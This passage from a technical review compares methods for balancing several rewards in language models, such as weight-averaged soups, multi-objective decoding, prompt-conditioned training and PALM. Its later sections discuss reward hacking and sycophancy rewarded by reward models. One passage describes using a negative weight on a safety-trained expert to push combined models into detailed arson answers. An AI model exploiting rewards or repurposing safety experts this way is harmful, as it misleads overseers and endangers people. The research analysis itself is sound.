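| Bone Soup with separate value models | 10.95 | 7.18 | 2.58 |

These hypervolumes are on a different scale from those in the previous table. The Bone Soup's lead on summaries is 25% here but was 84% in that table, so such percentages don't mean much. The rewarded soup slightly beats mixed-reward training on all three pairs, but its fronts include as many as eleven models, compared with at most six for mixed-reward training, and the extra models could explain the difference.

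Guidance helped most with humour and very little with summaries, where the averaged value models made the front slightly worse. Averaging the value models instead of running each one reduced the hypervolume by 8% for humour, 2% for harmlessness and 3% for summaries. The value models also passed a connectivity test, in which answers guided by averaged value models scored above the chord on both rewards for the two assistant tasks, and only a few points fell slightly below it for summaries. Averaging can therefore combine networks that predict rewards as well as networks that generate text.

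Guidance with a value model makes the system larger and slower, because it has to run two networks for every token. Training one value model also took about 22 GPU-hours. Xie and colleagues also tried guidance that needs no extra training, which favours tokens that the reward-trained models consider more probable than the starting model does. With averaged weights, this version reached 9.65, 7.17 and 2.72, the best result in the comparison for summaries, but it runs three networks per token.

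### Filling the gaps between mixed-reward models

Bone Soups places two mixed-reward models around the middle of the trade-off. A developer who has already trained several such models could also average the two nearest to any new target. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how closely the averaged model matches one trained directly for that target.

They used MODPO, an extension of DPO that trains on a weighted mixture of two objectives, and applied it to Alpaca-7B with LoRA adapters. The weight w is the share given to helpfulness, with the rest going to harmlessness. They trained a family of models at w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and chose targets halfway between them. To reach a target w* they averaged the adapters on either side, giving the upper one a share of

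λ = (w* − w_lower) / (w_upper − w_lower).

Setting w_lower = 1 − β and w_upper = β gives the Bone Soup formula. Here λ was always 0.5. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, then scored the averaged model and a directly trained one on 700 prompts.

| Target w* | Helpfulness, trained directly | Helpfulness, averaged | Harm, trained directly | Harm, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
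| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

Tsoi and Dönmez report that, over the two scores and every target except 0.5, the averaged models were 1.14 points away from the directly trained ones. The gap was 1.69 points when they used the nearest model in the family without averaging, and 2.40 when they chose from a smaller family of three models. Averaging did badly at w* = 0.9, where helpfulness differed from the directly trained model's by 2.06 points. They conclude that averaging covers the trade-off usefully but does not reliably reproduce direct training.

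Distance from the directly trained model is a poor measure of quality, however, because some of those models were bad. At w = 0.9, the averaged model was more helpful than the directly trained one and slightly more harmful. The directly trained model at 0.9 was less helpful and more harmful than its neighbour at 0.8, and those at 0.1 and 0.7 were also worse on both scores than the family members at 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.3, the averaged model was better on both scores than the directly trained one. If each model's value is w* times its helpfulness minus (1 − w*) times its harm, the averaged models score higher at four of the five targets and only 0.05 lower at the fifth. This calculation assumes that the two scales are directly comparable, but it is evidence against treating direct training as the standard to match.

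The most likely explanation is luck. Tsoi and Dönmez trained every model with only one random seed, and nothing in the theory would make a well-trained model at w = 0.9 worse on both objectives than one at 0.8. Averaging two runs reduces the effect of one bad run, which is what ordinary model soups were designed to do. Repeating the direct training with several seeds would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

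The averaged models also landed very close to the chord between their neighbours, slightly on the worse side of it. At every target, at least one of the two scores fell short, by at most 0.33 for helpfulness and 0.41 for harm. Neighbours this close together leave little room for an average to rise above the chord. The averaging method may also have hurt the results, because Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the adapters' A and B matrices separately, which introduces an error into the product BA.

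### Averaging during training

Another way to stop experts drifting apart is to average them repeatedly during training. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* trains each copy on its own reward for a while, averages the copies, and starts the next round from the average.

This places the method between the two that the earlier sections compared. Suppose each copy takes one step of plain gradient ascent from shared weights θ, with step size s and gradient gᵢ. The average of the copies is

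Σᵢ λᵢ(θ + s·gᵢ) = θ + s·Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ,

which is exactly one step of mixed-reward training with μ = λ. Merging after every step is therefore mixed-reward training, and merging once at the end is a rewarded soup.

The two-weight network from the first section illustrates the cases in between. Its best compromise, (0.2, 0.8), has a mean loss of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the best soup. Suppose each expert trains by small gradient steps and, in each round, covers half the distance to its own optimum in the direction where its reward is flatter. Averaging the experts equally after every round then converges to about (0.35, 0.65), with a loss of 0.91. If they cover only a tenth of that distance before each merge, the loss falls to about 0.80. With frequent merging, each weight can settle at its own compromise, which is not possible with a single average at the end.

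The coefficients shape every round, so the developer has to fix them before training and run a new sequence of rounds for each different preference. The developer could keep some freedom to choose later by leaving the last round's copies unmerged, but those copies would all be close to the compromise targeted in the earlier rounds.

### Training the experts as a mixture

*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains one system across many preference weightings in a single run, optimising the reward weighted to match each one. One variant states the weighting in the prompt. Another uses the weighting to combine learned sets of parameters, so training covers the mixtures that users will later request.

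Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply the parameter approach to current models. Their method, LambdaMix, gives a frozen language model one LoRA adapter per reward. Each training step works as follows.

1. Pick a set of preference weights. Training starts with equal weights and gradually includes more one-sided ones.
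2. Add the adapters to the frozen model in those proportions. The sum uses the finished products BA, which avoids the error from averaging A and B separately.
3. Let the mixed model write a group of answers to a prompt, and score every answer on every reward.
4. Rescale each reward within the group so that all rewards have the same spread, then add them up with the same preference weights.
5. Update the adapters with GRPO and a KL penalty.

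The combined reward updates every adapter that has a share in the mixture, so neither adapter is an expert in the usual sense. Each is trained to work with the other at many shares. After training, a user picks a mixture as with a rewarded soup.

Karouzos and Aletras compared this with plain averages of two separately trained adapters, several more complex merging methods, sets of five models trained on mixed rewards, and systems that take the preference as an input. They used three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. One task was to answer risky prompts helpfully but harmlessly. Another was to solve school mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or wording.

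On both tasks, LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every averaging method on all four models. For helpfulness and harmlessness on the 9-billion-weight Qwen model, it scored 0.874, and the strongest baseline of any kind, the prompt variant of Conditional Language Policy, scored 0.776. For each baseline model, including every average of separately trained adapters, at least one LambdaMix mixture scored higher on both rewards. On the mathematics task with the same Qwen model, LambdaMix scored 0.810, and the best baseline, a set of five mixed-reward models, scored 0.695. LambdaMix did best on every model except Olmo, where a system that routes between two experts and their merged model did better on both tasks.

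Karouzos and Aletras used the 9-billion-weight model to separate the effects of the method's parts. They kept the adapters and the training budget the same but fixed the mixture, the reward weights, or both at equal shares, then tested each result at the same eleven mixtures.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights together | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
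| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The mixture and the reward weights have to vary together to give users a real choice. If only the mixture varies, every mixture trains towards the same compromise. Varying only the reward weights keeps all the training at one mixture, so the adapters never learn to behave differently at others.

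In the last row, where nothing varies, the method is mixed-reward training for one fixed compromise, with two adapters instead of one. It still scored 0.820, above every baseline, including the sets of five models trained for five different compromises. LambdaMix therefore gets nearly half of its lead over the best baseline without any variation in preferences. Perhaps two adapters train better than one with these settings. Until someone gives the separately trained experts the same advantage, the main comparison overstates how much joint training improves on averaging.

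In the third task, which was harder for the method, the two larger Qwen models rewrote comments to remove clues to the writer's age, job and other attributes while keeping the wording. On the 9-billion-weight model, LambdaMix scored 0.386, below the routing system's 0.429, but it scored 0.438 without the rescaling in step 4. Plain averaging was also competitive at some settings. The rescaling improved the front on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, on two of four for mathematics and on neither model for rewriting, so a developer may have to try the method with and without it.

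Joint training needs fewer runs and sampled answers if it works the first time. For two rewards, LambdaMix used one run and 32,000 sampled answers, while two separate experts needed 64,000 answers and five mixed-reward models needed 160,000. LambdaMix and a two-expert soup store the same number of adapter weights, about 13 million. But joint training requires all the rewards at the start, and adding another means training the adapters together again. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two rewards at a time, so it is unknown how well one run can cover the much larger space of mixtures that many rewards would create.

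### Predicting which rewards conflict

This extra training is worthwhile only if the rewards compete. If one model can raise both, users have little to choose between. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a developer can predict competition between rewards from two measurements that take little compute. The first is the conflict rate, the share of answer pairs in the training data that the two objectives rank in opposite order. The second is the correlation between the two scores across answers generated by the model before MODPO training.

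Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other objectives, one of them in both directions, and trained MODPO models at five or six weights for each. The first four objectives in the table come from the HelpSteer dataset, where people rated the answers, and the last three come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. Many of the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, so they generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition. The last column counts any rise in both mean scores, however small.

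| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved | Both means higher with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | 0.98 | all | all weights |
| Coherence | 7% | 0.91 | all | all weights |
| Complexity | 20% | 0.10 | two of five | all weights |
| Verbosity, longer | 23% | −0.16 | one of six | all weights |
| Verbosity, shorter | 77% | 0.16 | none | none |
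| Honesty | 18% | 0.85 | none | all weights |
| Instruction-following | 16% | 0.88 | none | all weights |
| Truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | none | none |

With ordinary generation, correctness and coherence rose together with helpfulness on the human ratings, while more brevity meant less helpfulness. On GPT-4's ratings, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness never improved together with helpfulness, despite their high correlations. Tsoi and Dönmez attribute much of this failure to repetition. Some of these models averaged about 970 words per answer, and the repetition penalty cut the length by more than half and raised both scores by more than 0.1. Tsoi and Dönmez could not tell whether the answers had really improved or the scoring model merely gave repetitive answers lower scores.

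The scores with the penalty also make the apparent success on human ratings less convincing. Complexity and longer answers had almost no positive correlation with helpfulness, yet both rose with helpfulness at every weight. Complexity did so even without the penalty, if any rise in the mean counts. The gains for honesty were only 0.01 to 0.02, but most of the others were several times larger.

The conflict rate still identified the clearest trade-off, between helpfulness and brevity, which disagreed on more than three quarters of the pairs. It was much less useful in the middle of the range. Truthfulness, with a conflict rate of 19%, was the only objective that got worse at every weight with the penalty, while honesty and complexity rose despite having almost the same conflict rates.

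## Comparisons with methods that do not average weights

A developer can let users choose a trade-off between rewards after training without averaging model weights. One option is to run all the experts and combine their predictions. Another is to train a single model to follow preference weights written in its prompt. Most researchers who proposed such methods tested them directly against rewarded soups.

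### Combining predictions instead of weights

Multi-objective decoding, Shi and colleagues' method, uses the same experts as a rewarded soup but runs all of them at each step. Each expert computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The method raises each probability to the power of the user's preference weight for that expert's reward, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product. This applies the product of experts from the mathematical analysis one token at a time. The experts must share a vocabulary of tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture, which weight averaging does not allow.

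Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with PPO and compared combining the models' predictions with mixed-reward training and with soups that set λ = μ. On Reddit summaries, scored for quality and faithfulness, the front from combined predictions was generally above the other two. They also trained separate assistant models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combined predictions beat soups on every pair of these rewards, but mixed-reward training did better still on harmlessness and humour.

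A safety experiment used DPO to train two copies of Alpaca-7B, one on comparisons of which answer was better and one on comparisons of which was safer. Combining the two models' predictions again generally beat averaging their weights. MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weighting of the two objectives, did slightly better than both.

### The 12.8% gain

Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% gain over averaging (0.44 versus 0.39) with all three assistant experts and equal preference weights. The percentage means little because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every score would change no one's preferences, but it would reduce the gain to 3.6%.

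The same results show how much the coefficients matter. The last column of the table below gives the value to a user who weights the three rewards equally.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness expert | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour expert | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Soup, equal shares | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
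| Combined predictions, equal shares | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Soup, 80% humour expert | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 0.61 |
| Combined predictions, 80% humour expert | −0.09 | 0.48 | 1.55 | 0.65 |

Moving from equal shares to 80% humour raises the soup's value to this user by 0.22, more than four times the gap between the two methods. The humour expert alone does better than any combination. Shi and colleagues list ten weightings of the three rewards, and under each one the best single expert has a higher weighted score than both the soup and the combined predictions.

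The combinations can still be useful. The scores leave out the KL penalty, which is part of the objective that the product of experts maximises. Some users may also want every answer to be a compromise, even at a lower weighted score. But for a user whose preferences really are a weighted sum of these rewards, both combinations in the 12.8% comparison are inferior choices.

Combined predictions had the higher weighted score at seven of the ten weightings, and the soup did at the other three. When both methods used the same coefficients, the soup was more helpful at all ten weightings, while the combined predictions were more harmless and more humorous, so neither method dominates the other.

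The equal soup also scores below the three experts' average on two rewards, with 0.22 against 0.31 for harmlessness and 0.46 against 0.60 for humour. This contradicts the first hypothesis, which Rame and colleagues had found to hold on all their language tasks.

Weight averaging failed more clearly in a further experiment. Shi and colleagues trained three copies of Mistral-7B with DPO, for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped early to test the methods on imperfect experts. They repeated this with four different penalties for moving away from the starting model. Under every penalty, the equal soup scored lower on complexity and verbosity than all three experts. With the usual KL penalty, its verbosity score was 41.9, while the experts scored between 44.4 and 44.9 and the combined predictions scored 45.6. The experts' weights were probably too far apart for averaging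 them to approximate averaging the logits.

### Negative weights and models of different sizes

Multi-objective decoding can also use negative preference weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1. With a weight of 2 on the helpful expert and −1 on the safe one, it squares the helpful expert's probability for each token and divides by the safe expert's. This favours tokens to which the safe expert gives low probability.

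| Weight on the helpful expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the safe expert | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

When asked how to commit arson, the combined experts gave detailed and increasingly enthusiastic answers. A soup with weights of 2 and −1 also gave a harmful answer, but soups with weights of 3 and −2 or more extreme only repeated the word "Start". Shi and colleagues conclude that unsafe behaviour doesn't require training an unsafe model, because training for a reward also teaches a model what the reward penalises. Anyone who can run both experts could therefore use the safe one to make the other more dangerous.

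Bone Soups also uses negative shares, but without this kind of breakdown. Its models are probably closer together, so subtracting part of one changes the weights less.

In their last experiment, Shi and colleagues combined a coding model with 7 billion weights and two general models with 13 billion. The models' weight matrices have different shapes and can't be averaged, so there was no soup to use as a baseline. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone. Its score on school mathematics rose from 33 to 44, and its rate of toxic output fell from 5% to 0.6%. At least part of the gain in mathematics comes from the larger models, one of which scored 49.5 by itself.

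### Writing the preference in the prompt

Yang and colleagues introduced Rewards-in-Context in 2024. It trains one model by supervised fine-tuning on answers, with each answer's reward scores written into its prompt. The model then generates new answers, and the developer keeps those that score well on all the rewards and fine-tunes the model on them too. To get a particular trade-off, the developer writes target scores into the prompt. Choosing sensible targets requires knowing the range of each reward.

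Lee and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context had a lower hypervolume than a rewarded soup on two pairs of assistant rewards but a higher hypervolume on summaries. When they scored the same assistant answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, the front for Rewards-in-Context was far inside the fronts for the methods based on reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning had apparently overfitted the model to the reward models used in its training.

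Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found that Rewards-in-Context quickly spread its answers across the trade-off but then stopped improving. Their method, MO-ODPO, puts the preference weights themselves in the prompt and trains on answers the model writes during training. At each step, the developer draws a random set of weights, has the model write two answers, and scores both on every reward. The answer with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in a DPO update.

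Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the first answer wins by 0.78 to 0.56. With 80% on harmlessness, the second wins by 0.74 to 0.42. Training therefore favors a different answer depending on the reward weights in the prompt, so the model learns to pay attention to them.

Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with rewarded soups on two trade-offs, helpfulness against harmlessness and summary quality against factual consistency, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. To match the total amount of training, they gave MO-ODPO two passes through the data and each of a soup's two experts one pass. MO-ODPO's front dominated that of the ordinary rewarded soup for both trade-offs and both model sizes.

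The ordinary soup's experts were trained with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, so the result mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues therefore also averaged experts trained with online DPO, the algorithm MO-ODPO is based on. MO-ODPO offered better compromises between the extremes than this new soup, but no longer dominated it. The new soup reached the highest score on each individual reward and had a very wide front. Much of MO-ODPO's advantage over the first soup therefore seems to come from online DPO.

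A separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also compared 1,000 answers from each method. MO-ODPO had a higher win rate than every baseline, by 3% to 15%. The smallest lead was over a model that was also given the reward weights in its prompt but was trained with reinforcement learning, much like Jang and colleagues' Prompted-MORL baseline.

MO-ODPO's results depend heavily on how preference weights are sampled during training. When Gupta and colleagues sampled mostly one-sided weights for the assistant, it learned to be either helpful or harmless but not to balance the two. In the summarization task, sampling mostly balanced weights led the model to write nearly the same kind of summary for every user.

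Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the wide fronts. They implemented MO-ODPO with LoRA on Llama-2 7B, and the model gave similar answers whatever weights the prompt contained. Extra passes through the data improved the rewards slightly without widening the range. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to their own setting, because the original experiments used a larger model, full fine-tuning and longer training.

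### Training on the preferences that the model serves worst

An alternative, MAESTRO, changes how preferences are sampled during training. The prompt gives the preference weights, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and then describes each objective. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over shares that sum to 1. With two rewards, the distribution has two parameters. Small values produce mostly one-sided preferences, while large, equal values produce mostly balanced ones.

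1. Draw eight prompts with random preference weights, let the model answer, and score the answers. A scoring rule close to ranking within the batch keeps a reward with large numbers from dominating.
2. Change the distribution's parameters so that preferences with low weighted scores become more likely.
3. Draw 64 more prompts with preferences from the new distribution, and update the model with PPO on the μ-weighted reward.

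Step 2 is adversarial because it makes the training preferences harder as the model improves. Training on a fixed distribution can neglect a small group of users. For example, a change to the model that gains one point for 90% of users and loses one point for the other 10% raises the average by 0.8, so training favours it. Step 2 shifts training back towards the users who lost. However, it responds to low scores rather than to room for improvement, so it can also direct training towards preferences that no model could satisfy well.

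Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with five other methods, all starting from Llama-2 7B. On the assistant tasks, MAESTRO's fronts matched or exceeded those of mixed-reward training, one of the five. Another, Panacea, feeds the preference weights into the LoRA adapter instead of the prompt. The table gives hypervolumes (higher is better) over five random seeds for every method except mixed-reward training.

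| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Humour, helpfulness | Summary quality, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |

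MAESTRO clearly beat the rewarded soup on all three pairs, though its lead over the Bone Soup on summaries is far smaller than the variation between seeds. Training for harmlessness and helpfulness took MAESTRO 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half the rewarded soup's total. On that pair, the weighted score for each method's worst-served user was 0.76 with MAESTRO and 0.29 with the rewarded soup. On summaries, the two methods' scores for their worst-served users were about equally low. MAESTRO also stayed ahead on harmlessness and helpfulness when scored by reward models that no method had trained on.

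The adversary accounts for only part of this. For harmlessness and helpfulness, a fixed distribution of mostly balanced preferences covered the same range as MAESTRO but gave somewhat worse compromises. For humour and helpfulness, that distribution was the worst of the three fixed ones Lee and colleagues tried, and MAESTRO did much better than all three. The adversary's main benefit may be that the developer doesn't have to find the right distribution by trial and error.

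Describing the objectives in the prompt also helps MAESTRO, whose front got worse without the descriptions, especially for humour. The prompt describes humour as keeping answers brief and casual, with quick questions or playful asides, which is close to what the humour reward model scores highly. A stricter comparison would give the soup's experts the same descriptions.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the preferences during training. A small network outputs preference weights for each prompt, and the language model learns to answer according to them. The network then adjusts its weights based on the model's answers, so the two train together.

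### How the soups were run

All these comparisons come from researchers with competing methods, who trained the soups themselves. Shi et al. and Lee et al. both used the shortcut λ = μ instead of choosing λ on validation prompts.

The shortcut hardly affects a front's hypervolume, so it cannot explain MAESTRO's lead in the table. It may account for part of the gap in scores that depend on each user's μ, such as the 12.8% gain, the figures for the worst-served user, and the mean weighted reward over all users. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Lee and colleagues report a mean weighted reward of 0.98 for the soup and 1.32 for MAESTRO.

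Researchers sometimes tuned the competing methods more than the soups. Gupta and colleagues chose the distribution of training preferences separately for each task because MO-ODPO required it. Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same PPO settings for MAESTRO and both kinds of soup. They also repeated the comparison with Bone Soups, the strongest baseline, at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better front each time. However, they left out the extrapolation step of Bone Soups and found that its front collapsed for some training mixtures.

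No one has yet compared the two strongest alternatives in these papers with each other. Lee and colleagues discuss multi-objective decoding but did not use it as a baseline. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and a larger model might follow preferences in its prompt more easily.

### A small set of finished models

A developer could also train several models, each on a different mix of the rewards, and give each user the most suitable one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* presents PALM, an algorithm that chooses which preference weights to train models for. It starts with a fine grid of possible preference weights, trains models only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then discards any model that the others make redundant.

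With PALM, a developer can often tell that a model is good enough without training a better one for comparison. Suppose that models A, B and C from the first section's table are the best possible for users who put 100%, 50% and 0% of their weight on helpfulness, and that their values to those users are 8, 7 and 8. For a user who puts 75% on helpfulness, any model's value is the average of its values to the 100% and 50% users. Those values are at most 8 and 7, so no model can be worth more than 7.5 to this user. B is worth 7, so a developer who accepts a shortfall of at most 0.5 can use B instead of training another model.

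The final set is guaranteed to contain, for every possible μ, a model whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If training doesn't find the true best model for each μ, the shortfall adds to the tolerance. The paper also proves a limit on the number of models, but it is very loose. For two rewards and an error of up to 20% plus a small constant, the limit can exceed 550 models, while far fewer were enough in the experiments.

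| Task | Rewards | Grid | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer answers | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

On the safety and assistant tasks, the "models" are settings of multi-objective decoding, so adding another required no training. On the other two tasks, each model came from a separate fine-tuning run.

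The researchers compared PALM with sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random preference weights. PALM usually had the smaller worst-case shortfall, although it had obtained more models before choosing which to keep. The researchers did not compare PALM with rewarded soups. On the mathematics task, PALM trained between six and 13 models to offer three compromises. A soup would have needed two experts and could have offered any number of compromises, but without an equivalent of PALM's guarantee.

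PALM could be combined with model soups, because it only needs some way to produce a model for each μ. Evenly spaced coefficients can waste effort on models that behave almost identically. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on the two safety rewards gave nearly the same answer as a model with all its weight on one of them. PALM chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a distinct answer. A similar search could pick a small set of soups for users who don't know what λ they want.

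### Costs of training and use

The table assumes N rewards. "New reward" asks whether a developer can add one without retraining the existing models.

| Method | Models trained | Models in memory at use | Cost per token | Preferences can change after training | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-reward training | one per preference | one per preference on offer | one model | only among trained models | no |
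| Rewarded soup | N | one per average in use | one model | yes, by averaging again | yes, with one new expert |
| Multi-objective decoding | N | N | N models | yes, at once | yes, with one new expert |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 1 | one model | yes, in the prompt | no |
| MO-ODPO | 1 | 1 | one model | yes, in the prompt | no |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 1 | one model | yes, in the prompt | partly |
| PALM | 6–13 in its fine-tuning experiments | 3–5 in the same experiments | one model | only among kept models | no |

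Each λ needs its own soup, so if every request has a different λ, the system must either average the weights again for each request or store many averages. Gupta and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to using soups in a product, even with LoRA adapters. A model that takes preferences in its prompt can serve all these requests with the same weights.

Multi-objective decoding runs every expert for each token instead of averaging their weights, so three experts need about three times the computation of one. LoRA reduces the memory needed because the experts can share one copy of the frozen weights, but each expert still has to compute its own prediction.

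Soups and multi-objective decoding take the least work to extend to a new objective. MAESTRO can respond to a new objective only if the developer describes it in words. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed its prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, then tried the reverse. Changing the weights in the prompt varied the rewards over a range four to five times as wide as the same prompts did for the starting model. The model covered most of a front without training on the new pair.

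## Experiments with wrong or exploitable rewards

Most of the comparisons so far scored models with the same rewards used to train them. Those rewards only approximate what users want, so a model can score well and still give poor answers. Rame and colleagues argue that soups also reduce this problem, called reward misspecification, and list this among their contributions. How much a soup can help depends on what is wrong with the rewards.

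Suppose a developer has trained one expert for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The developer may have chosen the right criteria but weighted them wrongly, for example by giving harmlessness half the weight when users want to give it a fifth. Or users may care about something that neither reward measures, such as brevity. Exploitation, usually called reward hacking, differs from these faults because it develops during training. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well but overrate a kind of answer that was rare in its training data. A language model trained hard on that reward is likely to find such answers and produce more of them.

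### Wrong weights and Lemma 1

Lemma 1 of the rewarded-soups paper deals with wrong weights. Suppose the user's true reward is

R̂ = Σᵢ μ̂ᵢRᵢ,

where the true weights μ̂ᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. If the second hypothesis holds, some λ makes the soup Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ optimal for R̂.

The proof is short. If every μ̂ᵢ is positive, a model that maximises R̂ lies on the Pareto front, for the reason given in the first section. By the second hypothesis, some soup matches its score on every reward and therefore has the same R̂. (If some weights are zero, the argument needs a maximiser that is also on the front.)

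A developer who guessed the wrong balance can therefore correct it after training by changing λ. But the lemma relies on the second hypothesis, which fails even in the two-weight network from the first section.

The lemma also doesn't show how to find the right λ. A developer who already knows the true weights can set λ equal to them, but anyone else has to test several soups, as in the original recipe, for instance by asking the user to rate the soups' answers. The correction therefore needs some direct evidence of what the user wants, though a small sample of ratings may be enough.

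### Two rewards with the same mistake

A missing criterion usually falls outside the lemma, because R̂ is then no longer a weighted sum of the training rewards. Imagine a network with two weights. One, x, sets how cautious an answer is, and the other, ℓ, sets its length in hundreds of words. The user wants moderate caution and 100 words, but both training rewards favour 300 words:

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (ℓ − 3)²

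R₂ = −(x − 3)² − (ℓ − 3)²

R̂ = −(x − 2)² − (ℓ − 1)².

The experts are at (1, 3) and (3, 3), so every soup has ℓ = 3. The best soup for this user is (2, 3). It has exactly the caution the user wants but scores −4, while the ideal model scores 0. The second hypothesis holds exactly in this example because the two rewards have equal curvatures. Mixed-reward training does no better, since it also ends at ℓ = 3 for every μ.

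The result changes if only one reward has the error. Suppose the first reward had peaked at (1, 1) instead, with the second still at (3, 3). The experts would score −1 and −5 on R̂, and a soup with a 25% share of the second expert would score −0.5. Averaging can reduce an error only if the experts don't share it.

Length is a realistic choice for the shared error. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the superficial features that earn high scores from reward models. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an earlier finding that PPO training on length alone can perform about as well as training on a learned reward model. Two reward models could easily share a preference for length even if one is meant to measure helpfulness and the other factuality.

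The obvious remedy is to train another expert on a reward for brevity, so that adjusting λ can shorten the answers. Rame and colleagues suggest continually adding new and diverse rewards so that weighted sums of them come closer to what users want, but this works only for criteria that someone has noticed are missing.

### Captions scored by metrics outside their training

Rame and colleagues tested what happens when the evaluation reward differs from both training rewards. They took the captioning experts trained on BLEU1 and ROUGE, averaged their weights in various proportions, and scored the captions on the other metrics too, including BLEU2, which also takes shared word pairs into account.

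As the ROUGE expert's share grew, BLEU1 fell roughly in a straight line and ROUGE rose along a curve. On metrics that neither expert had trained on, the averages did better than the experts. The best λ depended on how closely the metric resembled each training reward. For BLEU2, for example, the best average was close to the BLEU1 expert.

This is the most direct evidence that soups help when the training rewards are incomplete. Rame and colleagues infer from the concave curves that averaging consistently improves on the endpoints. But a concave curve only guarantees that the averages score above the straight line between the endpoints, since its highest point can still be at one end.

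Some of the gain on CIDEr could also come from undoing part of the new training rather than from combining the experts' skills. The starting model's developers had already tuned it on CIDEr, which was not used to train the two experts, and an average of two experts is usually closer to the starting model than the experts are. A useful control would move each expert's weights part of the way back towards the starting model, without using the other expert. If that gave the same gain, the second expert would not be needed for it.

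The metrics also all compare a caption with human-written reference captions, so a gain on one often brings a gain on another. A reader's judgement can be quite different. BLEU1 gives "a man chases a dog" and "a dog chases a man" the same score because they contain the same words, even when only one of them describes the photograph correctly. Rame and colleagues consider such metrics impractical for measuring human concepts like helpfulness. The experiment is evidence that averaging helps with a criterion missing from training if it resembles the training rewards, but it is much weaker evidence about a criterion that both rewards get wrong.

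In the rewarded-soups paper, Rame and colleagues only suggest that soups could reduce the effect of some badly shaped rewards and some failed training runs. They concede that a model can still hack its rewards.

### Averaging the reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) addresses reward exploitation directly by averaging the weights of reward models instead of language models. It was a Google DeepMind project with the same lead researcher as rewarded soups.

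"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" attributes reward hacking to two problems. First, training moves the language model away from the kind of answers the reward model learned to judge. Second, the preference data is noisy, because people often disagree about which answer is better or rely on simple cues such as length and politeness. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, the people who compared answers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

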